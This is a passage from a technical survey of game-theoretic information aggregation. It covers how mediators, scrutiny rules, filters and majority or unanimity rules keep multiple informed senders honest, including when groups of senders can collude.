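Gerardi and colleagues solve this by varying the size of the reward. The receiver divides both 0.12 and 0.07 by $\sqrt{0.12^2+0.07^2}=0.139$, which gives 0.86 and 0.50. These are the probabilities with which she grants the officer's favourite action if the reports as a whole point to a strong or a weak enemy, respectively. With the remaining probability she acts at random. An officer with the same wishes who had seen a strong enemy would face probabilities of 0.99 and 0.11.

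An honest report is now worth 0.12 × 0.86 + 0.07 × 0.50 = 0.139 to him, and a false one is worth 0.12 × 0.99 + 0.07 × 0.11 = 0.127. An honest report is always worth more, because each pair of probabilities is a vector of length 1, and an officer does best with the vector that points in the same direction as his stakes, which is the one he gets by reporting honestly.

The method cannot distinguish two officers whose stakes have the same ratio once weighted by their beliefs. Suppose one officer would lose 0.7 against a strong enemy and gain 0.3 against a weak one, and has seen a weak enemy. Another would lose 0.3 and gain 0.7, and has seen a strong enemy. Given what they have seen, both care equally about the two cases, so they are in the same position. The theorem's assumptions rule out such pairs, which arise only by coincidence.

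The officers' errors need not be independent. According to Gerardi and colleagues, if the errors tend to coincide, a sender is more likely to be in the majority and less likely to be pivotal, so less scrutiny is needed.

It matters more that every new sender adds information. Best, Quigley and colleagues (2025) point out in *Divide and Confer* that this is why the conflict of interest fades in large groups. If a fixed amount of information were divided among more and more senders, the group would never learn more than it did at the start, and the senders and the receiver would disagree no less often. The paper leaves open whether comparing correlated reports could still lead to the first best.

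The two theorems also do not guarantee the first best to a receiver with a fixed number of imperfect senders. Kattwinkel and Winter (2024), in *Optimal Decision Mechanisms for Committees*, studied senders who share a known bias and each see one of two signals. They proved that the receiver can reach her first best only if she and the senders would never disagree after pooling their signals. When a sender with an unfavourable signal is pivotal under her preferred rule, the pooled evidence falls just short of what she requires. If that evidence is already enough for the senders, the pivotal sender will hide the unfavourable signal.

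### Informational size

McLean and Postlewaite had earlier developed the idea that a person may know a great deal but have little influence on what others conclude. In *Informational Size and Incentive Compatibility* (McLean and Postlewaite, 1999), they applied it to trade. Three sellers report whether their goods are worth much or little. Each receives 22 if the majority says "much" and 6 if it says "little", minus 1 if his report differs from the majority's. When their signals are accurate, a seller who exaggerates will probably lose 1 without changing the majority.

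They define a person's *informational size* as the smallest number $\nu$ such that, whatever he has seen, a lie would shift the conclusion by more than $\nu$ with a probability of at most $\nu$. The shift is the sum of the sizes of the changes in the probabilities of all the states. Among the five officers who are right 95 per cent of the time, if one of an officer's four colleagues disagrees with him, his lie lowers the probability of a weak enemy from 0.9999 to 0.95 and raises that of a strong one equally, a total shift of 0.10. A lie shifts the conclusion further only if the other four are evenly split, which has a probability of about 0.01, so his informational size is 0.10. For officers who are right 99 per cent of the time it is 0.02, although each of them alone is nearly certain of the enemy's strength.

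A small informational size does not by itself give an officer a reason to be honest. An officer who guesses at random has no influence, but he is equally likely to be in the majority whichever report he makes, so the test does not reward him for honesty. According to *Informational Size and Efficient Auctions* (McLean and Postlewaite, 2003), small payments are enough to keep bidders honest if each bidder's informational size is small compared with how much his signal changes his expectations about the others' signals.

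Giving each report so little influence has a drawback, which Gerardi and colleagues acknowledge. A sender who must spend time or money to learn the facts has little reason to do so if his report hardly matters. In the example with five officers, if the commander sets $\varepsilon$ at the lowest level that keeps reports honest, an officer who has seen a weak enemy is indifferent between the two reports. He would therefore do just as well by reporting "strong" every time without looking.

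### Officers who lie together

Two officers who plan together have more influence than one. If both have seen a weak enemy and both report "strong", they change the majority with probability 0.14, compared with 0.0135 for one officer who misreports alone. To deter them, the commander has to raise $\varepsilon$ from 13 to 44 per cent. If officers are right 99 per cent of the time, she has to raise it from 0.6 to 13 per cent.

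Gerardi and colleagues argue that as the signals become perfect, even a small $\varepsilon$ deters every group of fewer than half the senders from lying, and that the smallest group that can gain by lying grows without limit as the number of senders increases. They contrast this with many other mechanisms, in which two people can gain a great deal by colluding. Senders who always see the same signal are an exception, since they know one another's information and may gain by lying together.

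The rule does not stop three of the five officers from reporting "strong" whatever they have seen, which would let them decide every vote and pass every test. It is also an equilibrium for all five to do so, because a lone officer who reported "weak" would not change the vote and would fail the test if the commander picked him. In this equilibrium the commander never attacks, so the officers, who all want to avoid battle, prefer it to the honest one. Gerardi and colleagues say that adding features to mechanisms of this type can often remove such equilibria, but they do not attempt it here.

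If the senders can agree on a common strategy, the problem may have no solution. Zapechelnyuk (2013), in *Eliciting information from a committee*, studied a committee of experts who collude on what to disclose. He found that, under fairly general conditions, they will disclose everything only if no other outcome is better for all of them. The commander's plan fails this condition, because all her officers would be better off if she never attacked.

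### Would the commander keep her word?

After five reports of a weak enemy, the commander would rather attack, but the rule may tell her to hold back because she has picked an officer who wants to avoid battle. If the officers expect her to attack anyway, they no longer expect the reward and lose their reason to be honest. Gerardi and colleagues therefore assume that she can commit to the rule. They suggest that this is natural where lawmakers fix the rule before a case arises, as with juries, or where she faces a series of such decisions and wants to keep her reputation.

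A neutral mediator can replace her commitment if he hides enough from her. Suppose the officers report to him, and he tells her only "attack" or "hold back", without saying how they voted or whether he scrutinised anyone. Let her payoff be 1 for attacking a weak enemy, −1 for attacking a strong one and 0 for holding back. Without information, the most she can expect is 0. At $\varepsilon=13.2$ per cent, obeying the mediator gives her 0.43, compared with 0.50 from following an honest majority. Since 0.43 is more than 0 and she has only two actions, she obeys. When he says "hold back", she thinks there is only about a 12 per cent chance that the enemy is weak, because most such recommendations follow the majority's vote.

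The argument works in general when there are two actions. As $\varepsilon$ goes to zero, the receiver's payoff approaches what her preferred rule would give her. If that is more than she can get without information, she obeys the mediator when $\varepsilon$ is small enough.

This can fail if the commander has a third action, such as withdrawing, that she never wants to take but that one officer wants most. The mediator would recommend withdrawal only as a reward, so the commander would recognise the recommendation as one and refuse. He could avoid this by rewarding officers only with actions that she would take in some state, provided that the officers have a strict preference among those actions.

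Comparing reports can also make up for senders' lack of commitment. Atakan, Ekmekci and Renou (2021) showed this in *Cross-verification and Persuasive Cheap Talk* for two senders with the same preferences. The senders publicly choose which tests of the state to run, see the results privately and then talk directly to the receiver. In one equilibrium, both choose the test that a sender would choose if he could commit to revealing the result, and both report honestly. If the reports differ, the receiver cannot tell who lied, but Atakan and colleagues proved that she always has an action that is best for her under some belief she could hold and that leaves the liar no better off, whatever the true result was.

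In the earlier example of a product that may be good or bad, two sellers can both order the test that passes a third of the bad products, and the buyer buys only if both report a pass. A seller who lies alone makes no sale, so the sellers don't have to commit to disclosing the result. They sell with probability 2/3, and the buyer's expected payoff stays at 0. The check works this well because both sellers see the result of the same test, errors included, so honest reports never differ.

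## Two fully informed senders, 2022–2024

When two senders both see the state exactly, their honest reports always match, so a mismatch proves that somebody lied. The mediator cannot tell which sender it was, whereas with three such senders he could side with the majority. He therefore needs a response to the mismatch that leaves neither sender better off than telling the truth would have. In 2022, Arieli and colleagues worked out when such responses exist if the receiver has two actions.

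### One mismatch, two possible liars

The actions are 0 and 1, and $p(\omega)$ is the probability that the mediator recommends action 1 in state $\omega$ when both senders are honest. Suppose sender 1 prefers action 0 in state X, and sender 2 prefers action 1 in state Y. The table shows the probability that the mediator recommends action 1 after each pair of reports.

| | Sender 2 reports X | Sender 2 reports Y |
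|---|---|---|
| Sender 1 reports X | $p(X)$ | – |
| Sender 1 reports Y | $q$ | $p(Y)$ |

The mediator chooses $q$ without knowing whether the state is X and sender 1 lied, or the state is Y and sender 2 lied. In X, sender 1 wants action 0, so his lie pays if $q$ is below $p(X)$. In Y, sender 2 wants action 1, so his lie pays if $q$ is above $p(Y)$. Both stay honest only if $p(X)\le q\le p(Y)$, and no such $q$ exists unless $p(X)\le p(Y)$. (The opposite mismatch depends on what sender 1 wants in Y and sender 2 wants in X.)

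The theorem in the 2022 paper is that this condition is also sufficient. The mediator can keep both senders honest if and only if $p(X)\le p(Y)$ for every pair of states where one sender strictly prefers action 0 in X and the other strictly prefers action 1 in Y. To prove sufficiency, Arieli and colleagues gave a response to every mismatch. When sender 1 reports Y and sender 2 reports X, the mediator looks up what sender 1 wants in X and what sender 2 wants in Y:

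- If both want action 0, he recommends action 1.
- If both want action 1, he recommends action 0.
- If they want different actions, he recommends action 1 with a probability halfway between $p(X)$ and $p(Y)$. The condition puts these two numbers in the right order, so the halfway point disappoints whichever sender lied.

Since honest reports always match, the mediator never has to give any of these responses in equilibrium, however harsh they are.

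The halfway response needs a small repair because the paper treats an indifferent sender as if he preferred action 0. The theorem's condition does not cover such a sender, so $p(X)$ and $p(Y)$ may be in the wrong order. But a sender who is indifferent in X has no reason to lie there, so the mediator can recommend the action that the other sender does not want in Y.

The condition does not depend on how strongly the senders care or how likely each state is. The probabilities matter only to the receiver, who obeys if the rule gives her at least her no-information payoff $\beta$. However, the mediator must know which action each sender prefers in each state. The 2009 scrutiny rule does not require this knowledge, but it needs at least three senders and sometimes lets one of them choose the action.

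### Four classes of states

If neither sender is ever indifferent, every state belongs to one of four classes, and the theorem reduces to one condition for each.

| Sender 1 wants | Sender 2 wants | Condition on the probability of action 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | No higher than in any state outside this class |
| 1 | 1 | No lower than in any state outside this class |
| 1 | 0 | The same in every state of this class |
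| 0 | 1 | The same in every state of this class |

The probability must be constant where the senders disagree because the theorem applies in both directions. If sender 1 wants action 0 and sender 2 wants action 1 in both X and Y, then $p(X)\le p(Y)$ and $p(Y)\le p(X)$, so $p(X)=p(Y)$. The mediator can learn that the senders disagree and which of them wants action 1, but nothing more about the state.

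Arieli and colleagues wrote these conditions in terms of the probability of action 0, which reverses the first two. Their 2022 preprint mistakenly has "larger" instead of "smaller" in the condition for states where both senders want action 1. The conference version, *Mediated Cheap Talk Design* (Arieli, Geffner and Tennenholtz, 2023), has the correct word.

### A second seller or a rival

A mediator could do nothing with one seller in the example of the good or bad product. Two sellers who both know the quality and both want the sale are in the same class in both states, so the theorem imposes no condition. The mediator recommends "do not buy" after any mismatch and can choose any probabilities $p(\text{good})$ and $p(\text{bad})$ for matching reports. The buyer obeys if $\tfrac12p(\text{good})-\tfrac32p(\text{bad})\ge0$, which means $p(\text{bad})$ is at most a third of $p(\text{good})$.

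Within this limit, the mediator can recommend only good products, which gives the buyer her first best. Or he can recommend the good products and a third of the bad ones, which gives the sellers as many sales as one seller could make by committing to a disclosure rule. Whoever designs the mediator's rule decides which of these occurs.

If a rival who never wants the sale replaces the second seller, the senders disagree in both states. Then $p(\text{good})=p(\text{bad})$, so the buyer learns nothing and does not buy. The mediator can deter a liar only with an action the liar dislikes, but it can't tell which sender lied, and every action pleases one of them. Krishna and Morgan found the reverse for senders who speak in turn about a number, where a second sender helps the receiver only if the two are biased in opposite directions.

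The rival is an extreme case, because most opponents agree about some states. Sanesi and Vaccari (2026), in *A Case for Competition in Information Provision*, studied a receiver who wants action 1 when a number is above 0. One sender wants action 1 above a threshold somewhat below 0, and the other wants it only above a threshold somewhat higher than 0. The senders disagree between these thresholds, and by the theorem's argument the probability of action 1 must be the same throughout that range. Costless talk therefore cannot tell the receiver whether a number in that range is above or below 0.

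Sanesi and Vaccari assume that lying has a cost, which grows with the size of the lie. In the equilibrium they study, both senders report truthfully except in a narrower range around 0. They find that adding the opposed sender helps the receiver if that sender's cost of lying is high enough. It does not always help, because a single sender may reveal almost everything to a sufficiently sceptical receiver.

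### An example with six states

Arieli and colleagues' example has six equally likely states, here labelled A to F, and two senders with the same preferences. Each sender gets 1 if the receiver takes the action the senders want, and 0 otherwise. The receiver gets the amount in the last row if she takes the action she wants, and 0 otherwise.

| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
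| Senders want | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Receiver wants | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Worth to the receiver | 2 | 1 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 1 | 2 |

States C, D, E and F are disagreement states. Without information, the receiver takes action 1, which is right in A, C and D, and her expected payoff is (2 + 1.9 + 2.1)/6 = 1. If she knew the state, it would be 10/6. If only one of the senders talks to her, she ignores him and always takes action 1, because in the states where he wants action 1, she would gain 2 from it in A but lose 1 in E and 2 in F. His expected payoff is then 1/2.

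A sender who could commit to a disclosure rule would do much better. If he always got his way, the receiver would get only 3/6, from A and B, and she would not obey. To bring her up to 1, or 6/6, he has to give way sometimes, and he does so where it helps her most. He gives way completely in D, which adds 2.1 to her total, and 45 per cent of the time in F, which adds the remaining 0.9. He loses 1.45 of a possible 6, so he gets 4.55/6 = 91/120, or about 0.758.

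The mediator cannot use this rule with two senders. The rule always recommends action 1 in D and recommends it 55 per cent of the time in F. Suppose one sender reports D and the other F. If the state is D, the liar wants action 0, so the mediator must always recommend action 1. If the state is F, the liar wants action 1, so the mediator must recommend it at most 55 per cent of the time. The mediator cannot meet both requirements, because it receives the same pair of reports in either state.

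Because the senders always agree with each other, the theorem's condition amounts to a cutoff $c$. The probability of action 1 must be at most $c$ in B, C and D, where they want action 0, and at least $c$ in A, E and F, where they want action 1. For a given cutoff, the receiver does best if the mediator recommends what everybody wants in A and B and sets the probability to $c$ in the disagreement states. Her total over the six states is then

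$$2+1+(1.9+2.1)\,c+(1+2)(1-c)=6+c.$$

The best cutoff for her is therefore 1, which gives her a payoff of 7/6. The mediator then recommends action 0 only in B. Each sender gets 2/3, so they also do better than the single sender, who got 1/2.

### Why the receiver needs only four rules

The receiver's best rule in the example uses no randomness, and Arieli and colleagues proved that she always has a best rule of this kind. The mediator can carry out any rule by drawing a number $t$ between 0 and 1 at random and recommending action 1 in the states where $p(\omega)$ is above $t$. Each fixed $t$ gives a rule without randomness, which meets the theorem's condition because if $p(X)\le p(Y)$, then $p(Y)$ is above $t$ whenever $p(X)$ is. The receiver's payoff from the original rule is the average of her payoffs over all values of $t$, so some $t$ gives her at least as much.

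Few rules without chance meet the condition. If the mediator recommends action 1 in any state where both senders want 0, he must recommend it in every state outside that class. Within the class he is free to do what the receiver wants. If he recommends action 0 in any state where both senders want 1, the same applies with the actions reversed. Otherwise, he gives the senders what they want whenever they agree, and has one choice to make for each of the two classes where they disagree. After dropping the rules that are worse for the receiver, Arieli and colleagues were left with four:

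- Recommend action 0 only where all three players want it.
- Recommend action 1 only where all three players want it.
- Recommend what sender 1 wants.
- Recommend what sender 2 wants.

In the example, these rules give the receiver 7/6, 1, 1/2 and 1/2. She always obeys the best of the four. Recommending action 0 only when everyone wants it is at least as good for her as always taking action 1, because the two rules differ only where she wants action 0. Likewise, recommending action 1 only when everyone wants it is at least as good for her as always taking action 0.

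The receiver therefore reaches her first best in only three situations: both senders want action 1 whenever she does, as the two sellers do; both want action 0 whenever she does; or one sender always wants the same action as she does.

*Optimal Information Design in Sender-Receiver Cheap Talk Interactions* (Arieli, Geffner and Tennenholtz, 2024) showed that the senders can carry out each of the four rules without a mediator, in one round of direct talk. For unanimity on action 0, each sender says "0" in the states where all three players want that action and "1" in the others. The receiver takes action 0 only if both say "0", so neither sender can get action 0 by lying alone. After a mismatch she takes action 1, which is best for her if she believes the sender who said "1". That belief is much more plausible than those that direct talk about a number sometimes requires.

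### The best rule for the senders

The senders would prefer a different rule in the example. To find it, Arieli and colleagues start from the rule that always gives the senders their way and evaluate each concession to the receiver. They define the *resistance* of a disagreement state as the receiver's gain from getting her way there, divided by the senders' loss. Here the loss is always 1, so the resistances are 2.1 for D, 2 for F, 1.9 for C and 1 for E.

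For a given cutoff $c$, the mediator goes down this list and gives the receiver her preferred action as often as the cutoff allows, with probability up to $c$ in D and C and up to $1-c$ in F and E. He stops as soon as her payoff reaches 1. The table shows how often she gets her preferred action under three cutoffs.

| Cutoff $c$ | D | F | C | E | Each sender's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2/3 ≈ 0.667 |
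| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 3/4 = 0.750 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 9/19 | 0 | 43/57 ≈ 0.754 |

No other cutoff can do better, because the senders' payoff is linear in the cutoff between these three. Its slope changes only at a cutoff where the mediator has conceded all he can in the first few states on the list and the receiver's payoff is exactly $\beta$. There is at most one such cutoff for each number of states conceded. With $k$ disagreement states, the computer therefore compares at most $k+2$ cutoffs, including 0 and 1. It can evaluate each one in a fixed number of steps by keeping running totals, so the sorting takes the most time. For $n$ states, the total number of steps is proportional to $n\log n$, and doubling the number of states slightly more than doubles it.

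One lemma in the paper is not quite right. It implies that the senders' best rule needs only the probabilities 0, 1 and the cutoff. In the example, the best cutoff is 1, but the probability in state C is 9/19. The algorithm still finds the right answer because it checks the cutoffs 0 and 1 separately.

If the senders have different preferences, a similar algorithm finds the rule that is best for one of them. It must also choose the two constant probabilities for the classes where the senders disagree. Arieli and colleagues proved that it needs to consider only cases where the smaller probability is 0, the larger is 1, or the two are equal.

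In the six-state example, the two senders would not need the mediator if they could talk privately. The best rule for them always recommends action 0 in B and recommends it with probability 10/19 in C. In C, they would jointly toss a coin with these odds and both say "0" or both say "1", depending on the result. The receiver would again take action 0 only if both said "0", so a sender who disliked the result could not change it alone.

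### What the senders lose by knowing everything

The mediator gives the senders 0.754, almost as much as the 0.758 that one of them could get with commitment. Arieli and colleagues asked how large this gap can be in other games. In a game with three equally likely states, it can be almost the whole commitment payoff.

| | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both senders want | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Worth to each sender | 1 | 1 | 100 |
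| Receiver wants | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Worth to the receiver | 3 | 3 | 1 |

Without information, the receiver takes action 0 and has an expected payoff of 4/3. A mediator must recommend action 1 at least as often in Q and R as in P. If he recommends it with probability $x$ in P and she obeys, her payoffs in the three states sum to at most $3x+3(1-x)+(1-x)=4-x$. Always taking action 0 gives her a sum of 4, so she obeys only if he always recommends action 0, and each sender gets 1/3. A sender with commitment could recommend action 1 in P and R and action 0 in Q. The receiver would obey, because taking action 1 when it is recommended would gain her 3 in P and lose her 1 in R, and the sender would get 100/3.

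The senders would do better with less information. Suppose they could see only whether the state is Q. They would then want action 1 whatever they saw, since a state other than Q might be R. The mediator could recommend action 0 whenever their reports differed, and the rule that recommends action 1 unless the state is Q would work. For the same reason, the two senders in Atakan and colleagues' model, who choose what to learn, can do as well as a sender with commitment.

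### Filters

The 2024 paper by Arieli and colleagues studies this effect for a single sender who talks directly to the receiver. A *filter* is a rule, possibly random, that turns the state into a signal, which the sender sees instead of the state. It limits what the sender learns but not what he says. A sender with commitment also works with such a signal but, unlike a sender behind a filter, cannot lie about it.

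Their example is an art dealer with a piece that is equally likely to be an original, a good fake or a poor fake. The buyer gains 1 from buying an original and loses 5 from buying either fake. The dealer gains 1 from selling an original or a good fake, but loses 5 if he sells a poor fake, because the buyer will probably find out and ruin his reputation. A dealer who can tell all three apart would pass off good fakes as originals, so the buyer never buys. A dealer who knows only whether the piece is genuine would lose 2 on average by selling a fake, so he is honest. Both players then get 1/3 on average.

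The 2024 paper proves that, with one sender and two actions, a filter never needs more than two signals, one for each action, and needs to randomise in at most one state. An algorithm that sorts the disagreement states, much like the one above, finds the best filter for either player. No filter that makes the sender better off can make the receiver worse off. If the receiver would follow an unfiltered sender's wishes, he already gets the action he wants in every state and cannot gain from a filter. If she would ignore him, she gets $\beta$ without a filter, and she follows a filtered sender only if that gives her at least as much.

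In the six-state example, the best filter for the receiver sends the signal "0" in B and F and "1" in the other states. After "0", the sender thinks B and F equally likely. He wants action 0 in one and action 1 in the other, so he is indifferent and has no reason to lie. After "1" he is indifferent too, because he wants action 1 in A and E and action 0 in C and D. The receiver makes a mistake only in E, and her payoff is 9/6.

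The best filter for the sender is the disclosure rule he would choose if he could commit to one. After either signal he prefers the action that the rule recommends, so he reports the signal honestly and gets 91/120 without commitment.

| Six-state example | Each sender | Receiver |
|---|---|---|
| One informed sender | 0.500 | 1.000 |
| Two informed senders, best rule for the receiver | 0.667 | 1.167 |
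| Two informed senders, best rule for them | 0.754 | 1.000 |
| One sender, best filter for the receiver | 0.500 | 1.500 |
| One sender, best filter for him | 0.758 | 1.000 |
| Receiver sees the state herself | 0.333 | 1.667 |

The receiver thus gains more from limiting what one sender knows than from adding a second, fully informed sender. But someone must be able to impose that limit, which is difficult if the sender is already an expert.

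Arieli and colleagues also combined filters with a second sender who sees the same signal. If the receiver takes action 0 only when both senders say "0", each sender has to want action 0 after the signal "0", but it does not matter what they want after "1", because neither can change the action alone. The best filter then solves a linear program with one variable for each state. In the six-state example, adding the second sender leaves the receiver's payoff at 1.5. Each sender gets the same from always 0 as from always 1, so if he wants action 0 after one signal, he must want action 1 after the other. A second sender helps more when both are sellers who want a sale whatever the signal, because no filter can make one such seller credible on his own.

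## Three or more informed senders, and groups that lie together, 2023

With three or more fully informed senders, the mediator can follow the majority, so he does not need to know who lied when reports differ. No sender can change the recommendation alone, so incentive compatibility holds whatever the senders want, and obedience is the only remaining condition. In *Resilient Information Aggregation*, Arieli and colleagues state that, with more than two senders, an outcome is implementable exactly when it gives the receiver at least her no-information payoff $\beta$.

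In the example with six states, A to F, the mediator can now recommend whatever the receiver wants, so she gets her first best, 10/6, compared with 7/6 when only two senders knew the state. Each sender's payoff falls to 1/3, because he gets his way only in A and B. A mediator who favoured the senders could instead use the disclosure rule that a single sender with commitment would choose, a rule that two senders could not sustain. Each sender would then get 0.758 and the receiver 1. The senders' preferences no longer affect which rules are possible, and the mediator does not need to know them.

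### Why the majority rule is fragile

Gerardi and colleagues called the case of three or more informed senders trivial in 2009. The construction is simple, but it gives the senders no positive reason to be honest. If the others report truthfully, a sender's own report has no effect, so he would do just as well by lying or by reporting without looking at his information.

Telling the truth is also not a dominant strategy, meaning one that is best whatever the others do, although the 2023 paper calls it one. Suppose the state is F, where the senders want action 1 and the receiver wants action 0. If one sender reports F and another reports A, the third sender decides the outcome and can get action 1 by reporting A.

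The rule also has other equilibria, which the senders may prefer. Suppose the mediator recommends the action the receiver prefers in the reported state, and all three senders always report A. The mediator then always recommends action 1, and one sender reporting honestly would not change that. The receiver can do no better than obey, and each sender gets 1/2 instead of 1/3.

The senders can do better still by reporting B when the state is C, A when it is F, and the truth otherwise. They then get their way in A, B, C and F, so each gets 2/3, twice as much as from honesty. The receiver gets (2 + 1 + 2.1 + 1)/6, or about 1.02. She still obeys because this is just above the 1 she could get without information.

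Two of the senders could produce the same recommendations without the third, since two matching reports make a majority. Arieli and colleagues had listed collusion among senders as an open problem in 2022. According to the 2023 paper, collusion is easy online, where one person can also pose as several by opening extra accounts (a Sybil attack).

### Two standards for resisting a group

Nash equilibrium rules out only gains by one player acting alone. Halpern (2008), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, gives an example in which each player chooses 0 or 1. If everyone chooses 0, each player gets 1. If exactly two choose 1, those two get 2 and the others get nothing. In all other cases, nobody gets anything. Everyone choosing 0 is a Nash equilibrium, but any two players can both gain by switching to 1 together.

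As with conversations, a mediator's rule is *k-resilient* if no group of up to $k$ senders can misreport together so that every member gains. It is *strongly k-resilient* if no such group can misreport so that even one member gains, even if other members lose. With $k=1$, both definitions reduce to ordinary incentive compatibility.

The idea of resisting groups goes back to Robert Aumann in 1959. In 2006, Abraham and colleagues called the strong form "k-resilient". They argued that a group in which only one member gains is still a concern, because that member may threaten the others, pay them, or control their computers.

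Moreno and Wooders (1996), in *Coalition-Proof Equilibrium*, considered it too demanding to require that an equilibrium withstand every group's plan to deviate, because members would break some of those plans. Two prisoners who both plan to confess would gain by agreeing to stay silent, but each would then confess anyway. Moreno and Wooders therefore count only plans that no member or smaller group of members would want to abandon.

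This objection does not affect k-resilience when there are two actions and every sender knows the state. If all members of a group gain from a lie, they all want the same action, so they can choose the joint lie that makes this action most likely. No members could then do better by abandoning the plan, because their deviation would give the group a joint lie that makes the action even more likely.

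The majority rule meets both standards as long as $k$ is less than half the number of senders $n$, because the honest senders still form a majority. Five senders therefore protect the receiver against any pair, and seven against any three. *Minority-proof cheap-talk protocol* (Heller, 2010) uses a conversation in place of a mediator who only coordinates actions. This conversation also withstands any group of fewer than half the players, and in general no conversation withstands a group of half of them.

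### Four senders, two states

Once a group can contain half the senders, the senders' preferences matter again. The 2023 paper shows this with four senders, any two of whom may collude. The paper does not specify what sender 1 wants in state Y or what sender 4 wants in state X. In the table below, sender 1 always wants action 0 and sender 4 always wants action 1.

| | Sender 1 | Sender 2 | Sender 3 | Sender 4 |
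|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants in state X | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Wants in state Y | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose senders 1 and 2 report Y, and senders 3 and 4 report X. The mediator cannot tell which pair lied. Let $q$ be the probability that he recommends action 1 after these reports, and let $p(X)$ and $p(Y)$ be the probabilities that he recommends it when everyone honestly reports X or Y, respectively.

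- If the state is X, senders 1 and 2 lied, and both want action 0. Their lie must not make action 1 less likely, so $q\ge p(X)$.
- If the state is Y, senders 3 and 4 lied, and both want action 1. Their lie must not make action 1 more likely, so $q\le p(Y)$.

Together these give $p(X)\le p(Y)$, and no other condition on the senders is necessary. If at least three reports match, the mediator follows them. If the reports split two against two, he recommends action 1 with a probability halfway between $p(X)$ and $p(Y)$. A lying pair can then only make action 1 more likely in state X and less likely in state Y. Since at least one member of any pair wants action 0 in state X, and at least one wants action 1 in state Y, no pair can lie so that both members gain.

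A receiver who wants action 0 in X and action 1 in Y can still get her first best, but one who wants the opposite learns nothing, because the best rule for her under the condition has $p(X)=p(Y)$. If senders could only lie alone, the majority rule would give either receiver her first best.

The strong standard is much harder to meet here. Suppose senders 1 and 2 report X, and senders 3 and 4 report Y. If the state is X, senders 3 and 4 lied. They want different actions, so any change in the probability of action 1 would benefit one of them, and the mediator must keep it at $p(X)$. If the state is Y, senders 1 and 2 lied. They also want different actions, so he must keep it at $p(Y)$. Therefore $p(X)=p(Y)$, and neither kind of receiver learns anything.

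### An order on the states

The general theorem uses the same argument. Suppose the same list of reports could arise in state X through lies by at most $k$ senders who all want action 0 there, and in state Y through lies by at most $k$ senders who all want action 1 there. Then $p(X)\le p(Y)$. These inequalities order the states, though some pairs may remain unranked.

Longer chains of inequalities through several lists of reports add nothing new. An inequality between two lists exists only if one of them is honest, meaning that all its reports match. Any longer chain therefore passes through an honest list at least every second step, so it splits into the short chains already described. With $m$ states, there is at most one inequality for each ordered pair of distinct states, or $m(m-1)$ in all. Ten states and twenty senders produce at most 90 inequalities, although 616,665 groups of up to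 ten senders could lie and the mediator could receive $10^{20}$ different lists.

Finding the inequalities is also quick. One can check whether $p(X)\le p(Y)$ is necessary by asking what each sender could have reported in a list that ties X to Y, without searching through the groups. A sender can lie in X only if he wants action 0 there, and in Y only if he wants action 1 there.

| He wants in X | He wants in Y | He must report |
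|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | X or Y |
| 0 | 0 | Y |
| 1 | 1 | X |
| 1 | 0 | Neither is possible |

A list that ties the two states exists exactly when no sender wants 1 in X and 0 in Y, at most $k$ senders want 0 in both states, at most $k$ want 1 in both, and $2k\ge n$. The last condition is necessary because everyone who reports Y would be a liar in X, and everyone who reports X would be a liar in Y. Among the four senders above, one always wants 0, one always wants 1 and the other two can report either state, so the test finds $p(X)\le p(Y)$. It does not find the reverse inequality, because senders 2 and 3 want 1 in Y and 0 in X. (An indifferent sender never gains, so the test treats him as unable to lie in that state.)

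These inequalities are also sufficient. When the mediator receives a list that doesn't match, he finds the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit that the honest probabilities place on his response, and chooses their midpoint. The order on the states guarantees that the highest lower limit never exceeds the lowest upper limit. If he finds only lower limits, he recommends action 1, and if he finds only upper limits, he recommends action 0. He needs to compute only the response to the list he receives, not a complete table of responses, which would be very large.

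The best rule for the receiver, or for any one sender, therefore solves a linear program, which is a problem of maximising a weighted sum under linear inequalities. Computers solve such problems quickly. This one has a variable $p(\omega)$ for each state, and its constraints are the inequalities from the order and the condition that the receiver gets at least $\beta$. The best rule for the receiver needs no randomness, for the same reason as with two senders.

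In the six-state example, the three senders have the same preferences. The table shows how strongly the results depend on the size of the group that can lie together.

| Largest group that can lie together | Receiver's payoff under her best rule | Each sender's payoff under the senders' best rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.667 | 0.758 |
| 2 | 1.167 | 0.754 |
| 3 | 1.000 | 0.500 |

With three senders, the inequalities are the same as with two senders who act separately if pairs can collude, and the same as with one sender if all three can. The same pattern holds for any number of senders who share their preferences. A hundred such senders help the receiver no more than two would if groups of fifty can collude, and no more than one would if all hundred can.

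When preferences differ, strong resilience has an even simpler test. If $k$ is at least $n/2$ but less than $n$, then $p(X)\le p(Y)$ must hold whenever one sender wants action 0 in X and a different sender wants action 1 in Y. This is the two-sender condition applied to every pair of senders, so adding senders can only add restrictions.

Both forms ignore how strongly the senders care about the outcome, which matters if they can pay one another. A sender can bribe a colleague to join a lie only if he gains more from it than the colleague loses. A group would then lie whenever doing so raises the sum of its members' payoffs. Arieli and colleagues leave open whether their methods extend to this case. The counts above would no longer determine which pairs of states to order, because they do not measure how much anyone gains.

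### Sellers who collude

Two sellers could sell a good product because the mediator recommended buying only if both said "good". If they collude, they can both say "good" about a bad product too. The mediator must then recommend buying equally often whether the product is good or bad, as with a single seller, and nothing is sold.

A third seller restores trade if only pairs can collude. All three want the sale in both states, and three is more than $k=2$, so the test gives no inequality. The mediator can recommend buying only when all three say "good". When the product is bad, two liars then gain nothing as long as the third tells the truth, whereas under majority rule they would outvote the honest seller. With $n$ sellers, all $n$ would have to lie together to defeat the rule. But if one person owns all the accounts, their number does not help the buyer.

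Under the unanimity rule, a single confused seller can block the sale of a good product. Halpern calls a strategy *t-immune* if up to $t$ players who behave unexpectedly cannot harm those who follow the plan. In his example, everyone in a negotiation gets 2 if all stay. Otherwise, those who leave get 1 and those who stay get 0. No group gains by leaving, but one departure harms everyone who stays. The unanimity rule has the same weakness, which the majority rule avoids because fewer than half the senders cannot change the outcome, whatever their motives.

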